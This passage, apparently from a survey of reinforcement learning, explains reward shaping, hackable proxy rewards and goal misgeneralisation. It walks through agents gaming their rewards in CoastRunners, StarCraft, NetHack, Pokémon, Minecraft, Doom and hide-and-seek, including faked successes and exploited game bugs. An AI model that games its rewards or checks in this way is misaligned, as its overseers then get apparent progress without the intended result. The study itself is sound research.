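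The potential must be zero wherever the game ends, a condition that is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, worth 100 and 0. If the designer gives the worthless ending a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, a learner gets the most by choosing the worthless one. In a second example, two agents share the same payoffs. A large enough potential on their worst ending, worth −10, creates a new equilibrium there, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

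### What shaping cannot guarantee

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that reward is wrong. In our race, if the designer adds shaping but keeps the targets, circling still scores about 40 points more than finishing. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained an agent with a similarly flawed reward on a 5-by-5 grid. The reward came from a sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty, and the agent could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Osei added potential-based shaping to lead the agent to the dirt. After 500 rounds, the agent scored 23 of a possible 24 on the sensor, but it had covered two patches of dirt and taken none to the bin.

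The proof also does not establish how much the bonus speeds up learning, or whether training finds the best policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that for several learning methods the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's return, so a good potential acts as a good first guess. According to Klassen, the ideal potential would be the best return available from each state, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train the agent. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the bonus's usefulness depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the game's own rewards.

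The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which plays the online strategy game Generals.io, received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It also received a shaping bonus based on changes in a potential, a score weighted 30 percent on land, 30 percent on army and 40 percent on castles. A designer might put similar measures in a utility score, but here they only help the agent learn, because later bonuses cancel whatever it gained from a high potential.

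*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, without reward shaping, the earlier system settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The shaped version won 71.9 percent of its games against the unshaped one. The 2026 agent still became superhuman with only a reward for winning or losing, even though its practice games averaged about 730 turns.

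In a smaller experiment for the same paper, with four training runs for each kind of reward, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a lead of that size means winning about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, which means winning about 63 percent. Rewarding only wins gives a beginner infrequent feedback, but it can be sufficient with enough practice.

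### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Shaping adds something to a reward that is already right. Designers often have only a proxy, and would like to know whether training on it could make the opponent worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

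A learned opponent is trained on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the one that captures what the designers want. The proxy is hackable if changing the opponent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is really better, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

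Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy fails because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

Racing shows why an unhackable proxy is so hard to find. Say that first place is truly worth 10 points, second place 5 and a crash nothing. The designer uses a simpler reward, which pays 10 for a win and nothing else:

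| Driver | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always wins | 10 | 10 |
| Always comes second | 5 | 0 |
| Always crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Wins 30 percent of races and crashes in the rest | 3 | 3 |

If only the first three drivers are possible, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse driver above a better one, although it scores second place the same as a crash. The fourth driver, who wins some races and crashes in the rest, has a higher proxy return than the driver who always comes second, but a lower true return. Training on wins alone could therefore replace a reliable driver with a reckless one.

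Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may use chance, some change to a policy can nearly always increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. Small changes in the policy's action probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction the game allows. Under each reward, the return rises fastest in one direction. Unless that direction is the same for the proxy and the true reward, some small change raises the return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

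Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that every policy has the same return, or if both rewards rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but its theorem allows both. An opponent can learn nothing from a constant proxy. Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking identical because it adds the same amount to every policy's return from a given start.

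Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies avoids the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that any such list whose policies don't all behave identically has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not merely copy the true ranking. A studio could safely choose between the first three drivers by counting wins. A neural network that outputs probabilities can vary them continuously, so it isn't limited to a finite list. Limiting the choice to good policies, or to ones that hardly ever act at random, does not avoid the problem, because it still leaves room for small changes in every direction.

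A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training may never produce. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then yields less true reward than the base policy does. If ordinary players usually finish our race, the circling boat is reward hacking by this test.

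### The rewards of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is a well-documented example of an opponent trained on many proxies at once. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building called the ancient in each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for the program, so it is hard to tell which steps led to a win.

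OpenAI's team therefore rewarded things that players generally consider good. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the whole list:

| Kind of reward | Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 for the win, and 5 in proportion to damage to the enemy ancient | The actual goal of the game |
| Enemy buildings | 2.25 to 4.5 for a tower, 2.25 for a shrine, 6 for a barracks, 4 extra for unlocking the strongest troops | Measures progress towards the ancient |
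| Special item | 5 for gaining the Aegis, which revives a hero once | A large advantage for the team |
| Resources | 0.006 per unit of gold gained, 0.0006 per unit spent without using the courier, 0.002 per point of experience | Makes heroes stronger |
| Condition of a hero | 2 for a full bar of health, 0.75 for a full bar of mana (used for spells), −1 for dying | Keeps heroes able to fight |
| Courier | −2 for losing the animal that carries items | Protects the team's supplies |
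| Kills | −0.6 for an enemy hero, −0.16 for the final blow on a minor unit, 0.15 for denying the enemy a unit by killing one's own | Corrects or adds to other rewards |
| Lane | −0.15 per second in the wrong part of the map | Makes the heroes try different positions |

The reward function penalises a hero for killing an enemy because the gold and experience from the kill also earn points, and the total would otherwise be too high. A kill that brought 300 gold would earn 1.8 points for the gold alone, or 1.2 after the penalty.

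Health counts for more when a hero is nearly dead. Under the published formula, a hero loses 0.56 points for losing the first half of its health and 1.44 for losing the second half. The penalty for being in the wrong lane has even less to do with winning. According to *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an earlier description of the system, training assigned each hero to certain lanes early in the game so that the program would be trained on a variety of arrangements. In real matches, the heroes could go anywhere.

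The proxies can easily outweigh the goal. A hero gets 5 points for a win but 6 points for 1,000 gold. The designers found that heroes get many more points late in the game, when they are stronger, which would have skewed training away from the opening. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 40 minutes, 1,000 gold was worth 0.78 points, while a win was still worth 5.

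Another adjustment divided rewards among teammates. Each hero received (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where ρ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average, and τ is a number called team spirit. When one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.2 gives the first hero 8.4 points and the others 0.4 each. With a team spirit of 1, all five get 2 points. A low value made it easier for each hero to learn from its own actions early in training. dfarhi notes that the value rose from 0.2 to 0.97 in the 2018 version so that the heroes would learn to play for the team.

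Berner and colleagues say that they modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees do not apply. They do not apply to the reward for gold, for example, because a hero that gained gold and then lost it kept the reward, much as the bicycle kept its points for going forward. The designers could check the result by counting wins, and found that their first choice of rewards worked fairly well. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards probably still influenced how the program played.

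The discount made these intermediate rewards important. During part of OpenAI Five's training, the discount was about 0.9993 per step, which corresponds to a horizon of three minutes. A win 40 minutes away then added less than 0.0001 points to the return. In a small experiment, the team rewarded only the result and extended the horizon to an hour, so the same win kept about half its value. The program learned much more slowly than the version with intermediate rewards but, to the team's surprise, consistently beat a scripted opponent. It played the opening less well than that version but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game.

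### Practising against itself

OpenAI Five needed opponents as well as rewards. A beginner that plays only against champions loses every game, so it gets the same reward whether its mistakes are large or small. Against a scripted opponent, it might learn one trick that always works and then stop improving. In self-play, the program practises against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate and it wins about half its games. OpenAI started the program with random settings and gave it no human games to copy.

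A program that practises only against its latest version may learn to beat an early attack, forget how once it no longer meets one, and then lose to an early attack again. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its practice games against its current policy and 20 percent against older ones. The 2025 Generals.io agent first learned to imitate human players from recorded games, then practised against a changing set of its earlier versions.

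Self-play can also make a bad reward worse, because the same policy controls both sides. If each team earns points for kills and loses fewer points for deaths, both can gain points by taking turns killing each other. The ranking formula for the Quake III bots had this flaw. OpenAI avoided it by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the two teams' rewards always add up to zero. dfarhi points out that this also rewards defence, because a team that saves its tower denies the enemy the points for destroying it.

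Early in its training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over gathering resources, and fell far behind if the other team avoided those fights. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind.

OpenAI let the public play against the finished program for four days to see whether people could find other weaknesses. The program won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, though this includes abandoned games. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

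The program that beat the world champions was still far from the best that its rewards allowed. OpenAI trained a second version from scratch, using the final set-up and about a fifth of the computing power. After two months, the second version won over 98 percent of its games against the first.

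## What happens when the reward counts the wrong thing?

OpenAI Five's designers rewarded gold and experience, but they could check the result by counting wins. In the six cases below, the reward went up without the result that the researchers wanted, and they usually found out by watching their agents play. Each time, they had rewarded a proxy:

| Game | What the researchers wanted | What earned the reward |
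|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Finish the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats | The game's points |
| StarCraft II battles | Win as many battles as possible | Damage to enemy health and shields, kills, and a bonus for winning |
| NetHack | Fetch the amulet and carry it to the surface | The game's score |
| Pokémon Red | Explore the map | Screens that looked new |
| Minecraft | Craft tools, each of which helps to make the next | A new item in the inventory |
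| NetHack's Oracle task | Go deep into the dungeon and find a character called the Oracle | The Oracle's symbol next to the agent |

### Scores that rise without progress

OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal test of racing games, assuming that a boat with a high score would also be good at racing. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. According to OpenAI, the boat in the lagoon kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but still scored more than it could have by finishing the race normally.

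Nobody could have spotted this problem from the scoring rule alone, because it also depended on the targets reappearing and the boat having room to circle and keep hitting them. Dharna and colleagues think the boat probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions similar behaviour in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, where agents went round in loops for a small repeated reward.

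OpenAI suggested ways to correct the boat's behaviour but did not report fixing it. The company could have trained the program to copy human players, most of whom try to finish, or asked people to rate some of its races. OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. It also considered training the program on many similar games, so that it could learn that finishing usually matters, but warned that the program might generalise incorrectly to a new game.

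The reward in the StarCraft case included the real goal, but other parts of the reward could outweigh it. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) set up 14 small battles in StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted opponent controls the other. The goal is to win as often as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. Some enemies belong to a race called the Protoss, whose shields grow back when nobody is attacking them.

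Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents exploited these shields. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they let its shield recover and then damaged it again, over and over.

The challenge scales its rewards so that the total should be at most 20. Suppose there is one enemy with 50 points of health and 50 of shields, and the bonuses for killing it and winning add up to 100. Each of these 200 points is then worth 0.1, so a straightforward win earns 20. An agent that only removes the shield and backs away earns 5 each time. Doing this five times earns 25, more than it would get for winning, although it will lose when time runs out.

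Dharna and colleagues say that this exploit was patched, but it appeared again in later work. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a learning method called MA-Trace mastered all but one of the battles it was tested on. In that battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range, so the Stalkers have to shoot, retreat and shoot again. The agents soon won almost every time, but later in training their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The researchers concluded that the agents were keeping enemies alive to damage their shields again.

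*SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter version of the challenge, still warns that the total reward in the original can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. The patch may not have reached every user, or may not have fully worked.

Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a simpler reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, which shield damage cannot increase. But the MA-Trace researchers say most of the battles are too hard to learn from wins and losses alone, and early agents trained without the extra rewards exploited a gap in the game's engine instead.

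### Who decided to camp in NetHack?

The 2021 NetHack competition ranked entries first by how often they won the game, which was the right goal, then by their median score and then by their average score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

The organisers knew that score was an imperfect measure. Human players who win average 6.98 million points, so a higher score usually goes with more progress, but some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. The best program in the competition had a median score of 5,300, and at that level a player can gain points without getting much closer to the amulet.

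Using the median also favoured caution. Suppose a bold program scores 30,000 in one game out of 20 and 1,000 in the others, while a cautious one always scores 2,000. The bold program has a higher average, 2,450, but its median is only 1,000, so the cautious program ranks higher. The competition made every program play weak characters, such as tourists and healers, as well as strong ones. Keeping the weak ones near the entrance protected them from dangerous monsters, but many of them probably starved as a result, because a character who doesn't explore runs out of food.

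Hambro and colleagues describe some of the camping on early levels as intentional, so Dharna and colleagues are only partly right that many high-scoring agents "learned" to do it. The best entry in the neural-network category, by a team called RAPH, seems to have stayed mostly on the first level. RAPH had trained a network only for fighting and had written the rules for exploring the dungeon by hand, so its camping was probably scripted by people trying to score well in the competition. Some programs ended a game early once they had passed a certain score, to save evaluation time.

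The same score can also encourage the opposite mistake. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this score. The agent hurried down through the dungeon, because new levels bring points and gold, and reached dangerous monsters before it had enough experience to fight them.

For later competitions, Hambro and colleagues suggested ranking programs by the achievements they reach on the way to winning. That would make camping less useful, but achievements would also be a proxy, and somebody would still have to check that programs don't collect the easy ones and stop.

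### A reward for new sights

In Pokémon Red, a player may take tens of thousands of steps before earning a badge, so a beginner gets very little feedback from the game's main goals. Whidden, a developer whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, tried rewarding an agent for seeing new things. The program shrank each screen to a small image and compared it with the images it had already stored. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new image.

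At first, the reward for new screens worked well, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. Suppose the water has 8 animation frames, the flowers have 4, and two people can each stand in 10 places. The same spot can produce 8 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 3,200 different screens. Walking to the next town also produces new screens, but it takes longer and the agent has to learn the way.

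Whidden fixed the reward by raising the threshold, so an image had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This presumably worked because moving flowers change less of the picture than a new street does. In a game where a waterfall fills the screen, one threshold might not separate animation from new places.

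Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, because an agent rewarded for novelty could watch random static on a television forever. Dharna and colleagues point out that the Pokémon agent was vulnerable partly because it saw pixels. If it had received a list of objects instead, a flower would have looked the same in every frame. But an agent might then find a way to produce new lists of objects, so changing what it sees could leave the same problem in another form.

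### Faulty checks for success

A reward can be meant for the right achievement but depend on a faulty test for it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained a program to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, first by imitating people in online videos and then with reinforcement learning. A skilled person needs about 50 seconds, or roughly 970 consecutive actions, to make wooden planks and a crafting table. The table is needed to make a wooden pickaxe, which leads to better tools.

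Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent got credit for items without making them. It clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the ingredients had moved into place. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent could not use it and the game did not count it as crafted. The agent still got credit because the reward function checked only whether the item was there.

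The agent therefore got its reward for a crafting table but had no table on which to make a pickaxe. The researchers thought this was the main reason it failed to learn even the steps leading up to the pickaxe.

The problem did not occur when training started from a different version of the program, which had concentrated on the first few minutes of human games. People nearly always make a table and simple tools in those minutes, so this version was already more likely to craft properly. The loophole was still there, but once an agent can make real tools and use them to reach valuable materials, it loses more reward by making a phantom table than it gains.

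The Oracle task in NetHack led to a stranger exploit. The Oracle lives several levels down, so an agent should have to learn to fight, explore and survive before finding it. The task gives an agent 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing before that, so Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward based on a language model's judgement.

The researchers showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which it preferred. They used its preferences to train a reward function that gave the agent points for messages that suggested progress. They also reduced the reward for repeated messages so that the agent could not keep earning the full amount for the same event.

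The agent often completed the task, but it almost never left the first level. Instead, it learned to do the following:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked.
4. Wait until it hallucinated that the monster was the Oracle.

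During a hallucination, monsters keep changing appearance at random. The program that awarded the 50 points checked for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent, but not whether the agent was hallucinating. The longer the agent stayed beside a monster, the more likely it was to see the Oracle's symbol. If there were 300 equally likely appearances and a new one each turn, the chance would be 3 percent over 10 turns and 28 percent over 100. An agent that killed the monster straight away would lose this opportunity.

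Dharna and colleagues give the agent's success rate as 40 percent, while the 2023 version of Klissarov and colleagues' paper gives about 30 percent. Either figure looked like a breakthrough because no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

An agent trained only on the 50-point reward did not find the trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the language model's reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the faulty check. They call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that combining two rewards can lead to bad behaviour even if each leads to acceptable behaviour on its own.

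A small change in the prompt's wording also had a large effect on the agent's behaviour. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, the model's preferences changed slightly, and the agent trained on them learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The researchers then tested a repaired task that counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still did well, but it succeeded less often.

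### Do stronger agents exploit more?

Pan and colleagues carried out an early systematic test of this question. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulations, covering road traffic, a COVID epidemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. For each one, they also defined a true reward, which they used to judge the agents but not to train them. They then varied the agents' capability in four ways:

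- the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000
- the length of training
- how precisely the agent could control its actions
- how accurately it could observe its surroundings

The first comparison, of network sizes, covered all nine rewards. Larger networks got a lower true reward in five cases. The fall was sudden in three traffic simulation cases and one COVID simulation case, but not in the fifth case, which was in diabetes treatment. With the two Riverraid rewards, the true reward did not fall as networks grew.

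One traffic case shows how the true reward can fall suddenly. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth, controlled by the agent, is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten slow to 50 kilometres an hour. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine continue at 60, and the average across all ten is higher, at 54. Smaller networks learned to join the traffic, while larger ones learned to stop the car, leaving its passengers stuck. Few options lie between joining and stopping, so the true reward fell sharply once networks were large enough to learn to stop.

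In Riverraid, a player flies a plane along a river, shooting enemies. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more. The flawed reward did little harm here because longer flights raised both measures. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting.

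For the other Riverraid test, the true reward was for surviving while flying smoothly, but the training reward gave too little weight to smoothness. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Network size did not cause a drop.

Choosing a proxy that usually rises and falls with the true reward does not always prevent trouble. Pan and colleagues also compared the two rewards over 30 runs of each agent. The rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, yet training still lowered the true reward, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

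More recent cases give mixed evidence on whether stronger agents exploit more. The MA-Trace agents learned to win before they learned to exploit the shields, so in that battle more training led to more exploitation. The hallucinating agent also supports the idea. Dharna and colleagues report a suggestion that the language model's reward made the agent's search more powerful, so it came across rarer parts of the game. But this was not a controlled test of strength, and the agent trained with the reworded prompt used the same language model without learning the trick.

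In Minecraft, the more capable agent exploited the flawed reward less. A less capable agent gained from a phantom crafting table because it could not yet do anything useful with a real one, while an agent that could make and use tools could earn far more reward by crafting properly.

The difference seems to depend on how much reward the exploit brings compared with skilled play of the intended kind. In CoastRunners, circling scored more than finishing the race could, so a better driver had no reason to stop circling. In Minecraft, playing as intended eventually brought more reward than the glitch. Greater skill can therefore make an agent more likely to find an exploit, but it can also make the exploit less worthwhile. A designer who knows only that an agent has become stronger can't tell which effect will be larger.

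### Are these just mistakes that somebody can patch?

A sceptic could call these ordinary design errors. Whidden fixed the Pokémon reward by changing one number, and Klissarov and colleagues fixed the Oracle task by adding one condition. Once somebody has seen the agent eat the yellow mold, the missing check is obvious, and writing it requires no new theory of machine learning.

A loophole in a reward can go unnoticed until an agent is capable enough to exploit it. Researchers released the NetHack Learning Environment, which includes the Oracle task, in 2020, and Klissarov and colleagues described the hallucination trick in 2023. Earlier agents had failed at the task without revealing the loophole. To use it, an agent had to survive for thousands of turns, eat the right corpse and then avoid attacking a monster. Weaker agents couldn't do this reliably enough to learn from it, so tests with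 them would have made the reward look safe.

Researchers may also miss the problem if they look only at the reward. The hallucinating agent's number of successes suggested that it had solved a very hard task, and the researchers had to examine its behaviour to discover that it had not. The StarCraft agents' reward was also rising, which would have looked like steady improvement without a separate count of wins. Both problems are easy to patch, but researchers can't tell from the number they watch during training that a patch is needed.

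Stopping an exploit also does not necessarily achieve the intended goal. In the cleaning experiment described earlier, where an agent hid dirt under rugs, Osei tried to fix the problem by penalising the agent for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt when time ran out. Half of the examples in each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning, because an untrained agent is much more likely to cover dirt by chance than to carry it to the bin.

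After 800 rounds of training, the agent no longer covered any dirt. It took two of the four patches to the bin, was still carrying a third when time ran out, and never picked up the fourth. Its sensor score was the same as before the repair.

Osei could penalise both ways of cheating because the experiment was small enough to list everything that could happen to a patch of dirt. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster, and the designers of the Oracle task would have had to anticipate the yellow mold before any agent ate one. Dharna and colleagues say that experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and they recommend distrusting a new one even after extensive tests.

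## What can still surprise designers when the reward is right?

Go hardly needs a proxy reward, because designers want the program to win and can give it 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A program trained on a reward like this can still surprise them by finding a strategy that people had dismissed, exploiting a fault in the game, or learning something in training that fails in new situations.

### Moves that looked like mistakes

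In March 2016, AlphaGo puzzled players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, about the move. It was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake.

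According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. The program had learned from human games which moves people tend to play, but it also looked ahead and estimated how likely each move was to win. It could therefore choose an unpopular move if its search rated that move highly enough.

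A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Silver recalls that during 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some with its own. Professionals now study these new sequences.

In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet all their chips at any time. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that people usually bet $25 to $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if they feel adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot that size. Strong players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason.

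A huge bet can work because it lets Libratus bluff almost as often as it has a winning hand. If Libratus bets 100 dollars into a pot of 100, its opponent risks 100 to win 200, so calling pays if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. If Libratus bets 10,000 into the same pot, the opponent risks 10,000 to win 10,100, and calling pays only if more than 49.8 percent are bluffs. Brown remembers experts with the second-best possible hand sitting for five minutes, unable to decide.

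The professionals received a list of all the program's hands at the end of each day and still lost. Afterwards, many of them said they would use overbets more. When experts study a strange move and then copy it, as they did with both programs, it is probably a good move. Diplodocus's retreat from its homeland is probably good too, since Zijlstra adopted a milder form of it.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

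In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of agents played in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place. According to *Emergent tool use*, the hiders got a reward of 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the full paper, adds that a game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent of them the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp either. The teams' strategies nevertheless developed in six stages:

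1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders used boxes to block doorways and build shelters.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach before hiding.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" on the box to the shelter.
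6. The hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

Each team's success gave the other a reason to change. Once the hiders had a good shelter, the seekers lost a point at almost every step, so they scored much better than usual whenever they happened to use a ramp to get over the wall.

This took a lot of practice. In OpenAI's measurements of training speed, the standard set-up reached the fourth stage after 34 hours and 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps. Versions that learned from smaller batches of experience did not reach it in the time allowed, and agents that practised in less varied layouts went through fewer stages. A tester who stopped after 300 million games would have seen ramps and shelters but no surfing.

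Surfing works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, which it can do even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and holds on to it, the force moves the box too. OpenAI's researchers had not known that their game allowed this.

The hiders also exploited faults in the game. They learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game, so the seekers couldn't use it. In an early version without outer walls, they learned to pick up a piece of wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders would always win this way. In OpenAI's captions, as repeated by Packt Hub, the hiders took a box instead of a wall, and did so only "in rare cases". OpenAI enclosed the space and took 10 points from any agent that went too far outside it.

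The hiders did stay hidden, so the reward measured the right thing. The designers had assumed that ramps would stay inside the walls and that nobody could ride a box by pulling on it, but they had not built those assumptions into the game.

### Fighters that left the battlefield

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover were exploiting extra rewards for damage. Removing those rewards led to another surprise, which Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, described to Dharna and colleagues. In the first experiments that rewarded only the result of a battle, the reward was rising, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight.

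When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the research software controlled them. Outside that area, StarCraft II's built-in AI took over the units and fought fairly competently. The agents had learned to leave without anyone programming them to, but programmers had written the tactics that won the battles. A spectator who saw only the fighting could easily have thought the agents had learned those tactics too.

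The researchers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. They did not need to change the reward, because it had correctly recorded a win each time.

### Fireballs that never formed

An agent can also exploit a simulation that was itself learned. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted to train an agent for the shooter Doom with less computation than playing the real game would take. They trained one neural network to compress the game's images and another to predict what would happen next. Together, the two networks imitated Doom, and a small third program learned to play inside the imitation.

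The agent scored highly in the imitation. Dharna and colleagues quote Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation that the agent had found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some rounds. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way.

This trick does not work in the real Doom. The second network had learned from recorded play, so its predictions were reliable only for situations like those in the recordings. Training rewarded the agent for high scores even in strange situations where the predictions were wrong. These errors were easier to find because the agent could observe the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory.

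As in hide-and-seek, the fault was in the game the agent practised on. But the hiders' tricks worked every time they played, while the Doom agent's trick failed as soon as the agent played the game its designers cared about.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of each level and the coin is always at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

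In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. The agents became good at getting it. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

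This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though the reward in training was correct. A policy that heads for the coin and one that just heads right would both earn 10 on each of the 100,000 training levels if they completed them all. The reward therefore doesn't favour the first policy, and heading right may be easier to learn.

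The agents did get some of the displaced coins, but a comparison with random movement shows how little the coin mattered. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent, just by running into it. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from being better at staying alive.

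Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned to do instead. In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it went through and continued to the right.

The part of the program that predicted future rewards made its highest predictions when the agent was beside the wall, and showing it a coin made no noticeable difference. Two parts of one program, trained together on the same reward, had therefore learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

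### More ways to learn the wrong goal

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and it made sense to collect them all. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, five of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all ten before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

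It isn't always obvious which goal is wrong. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A person might have guessed either way, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

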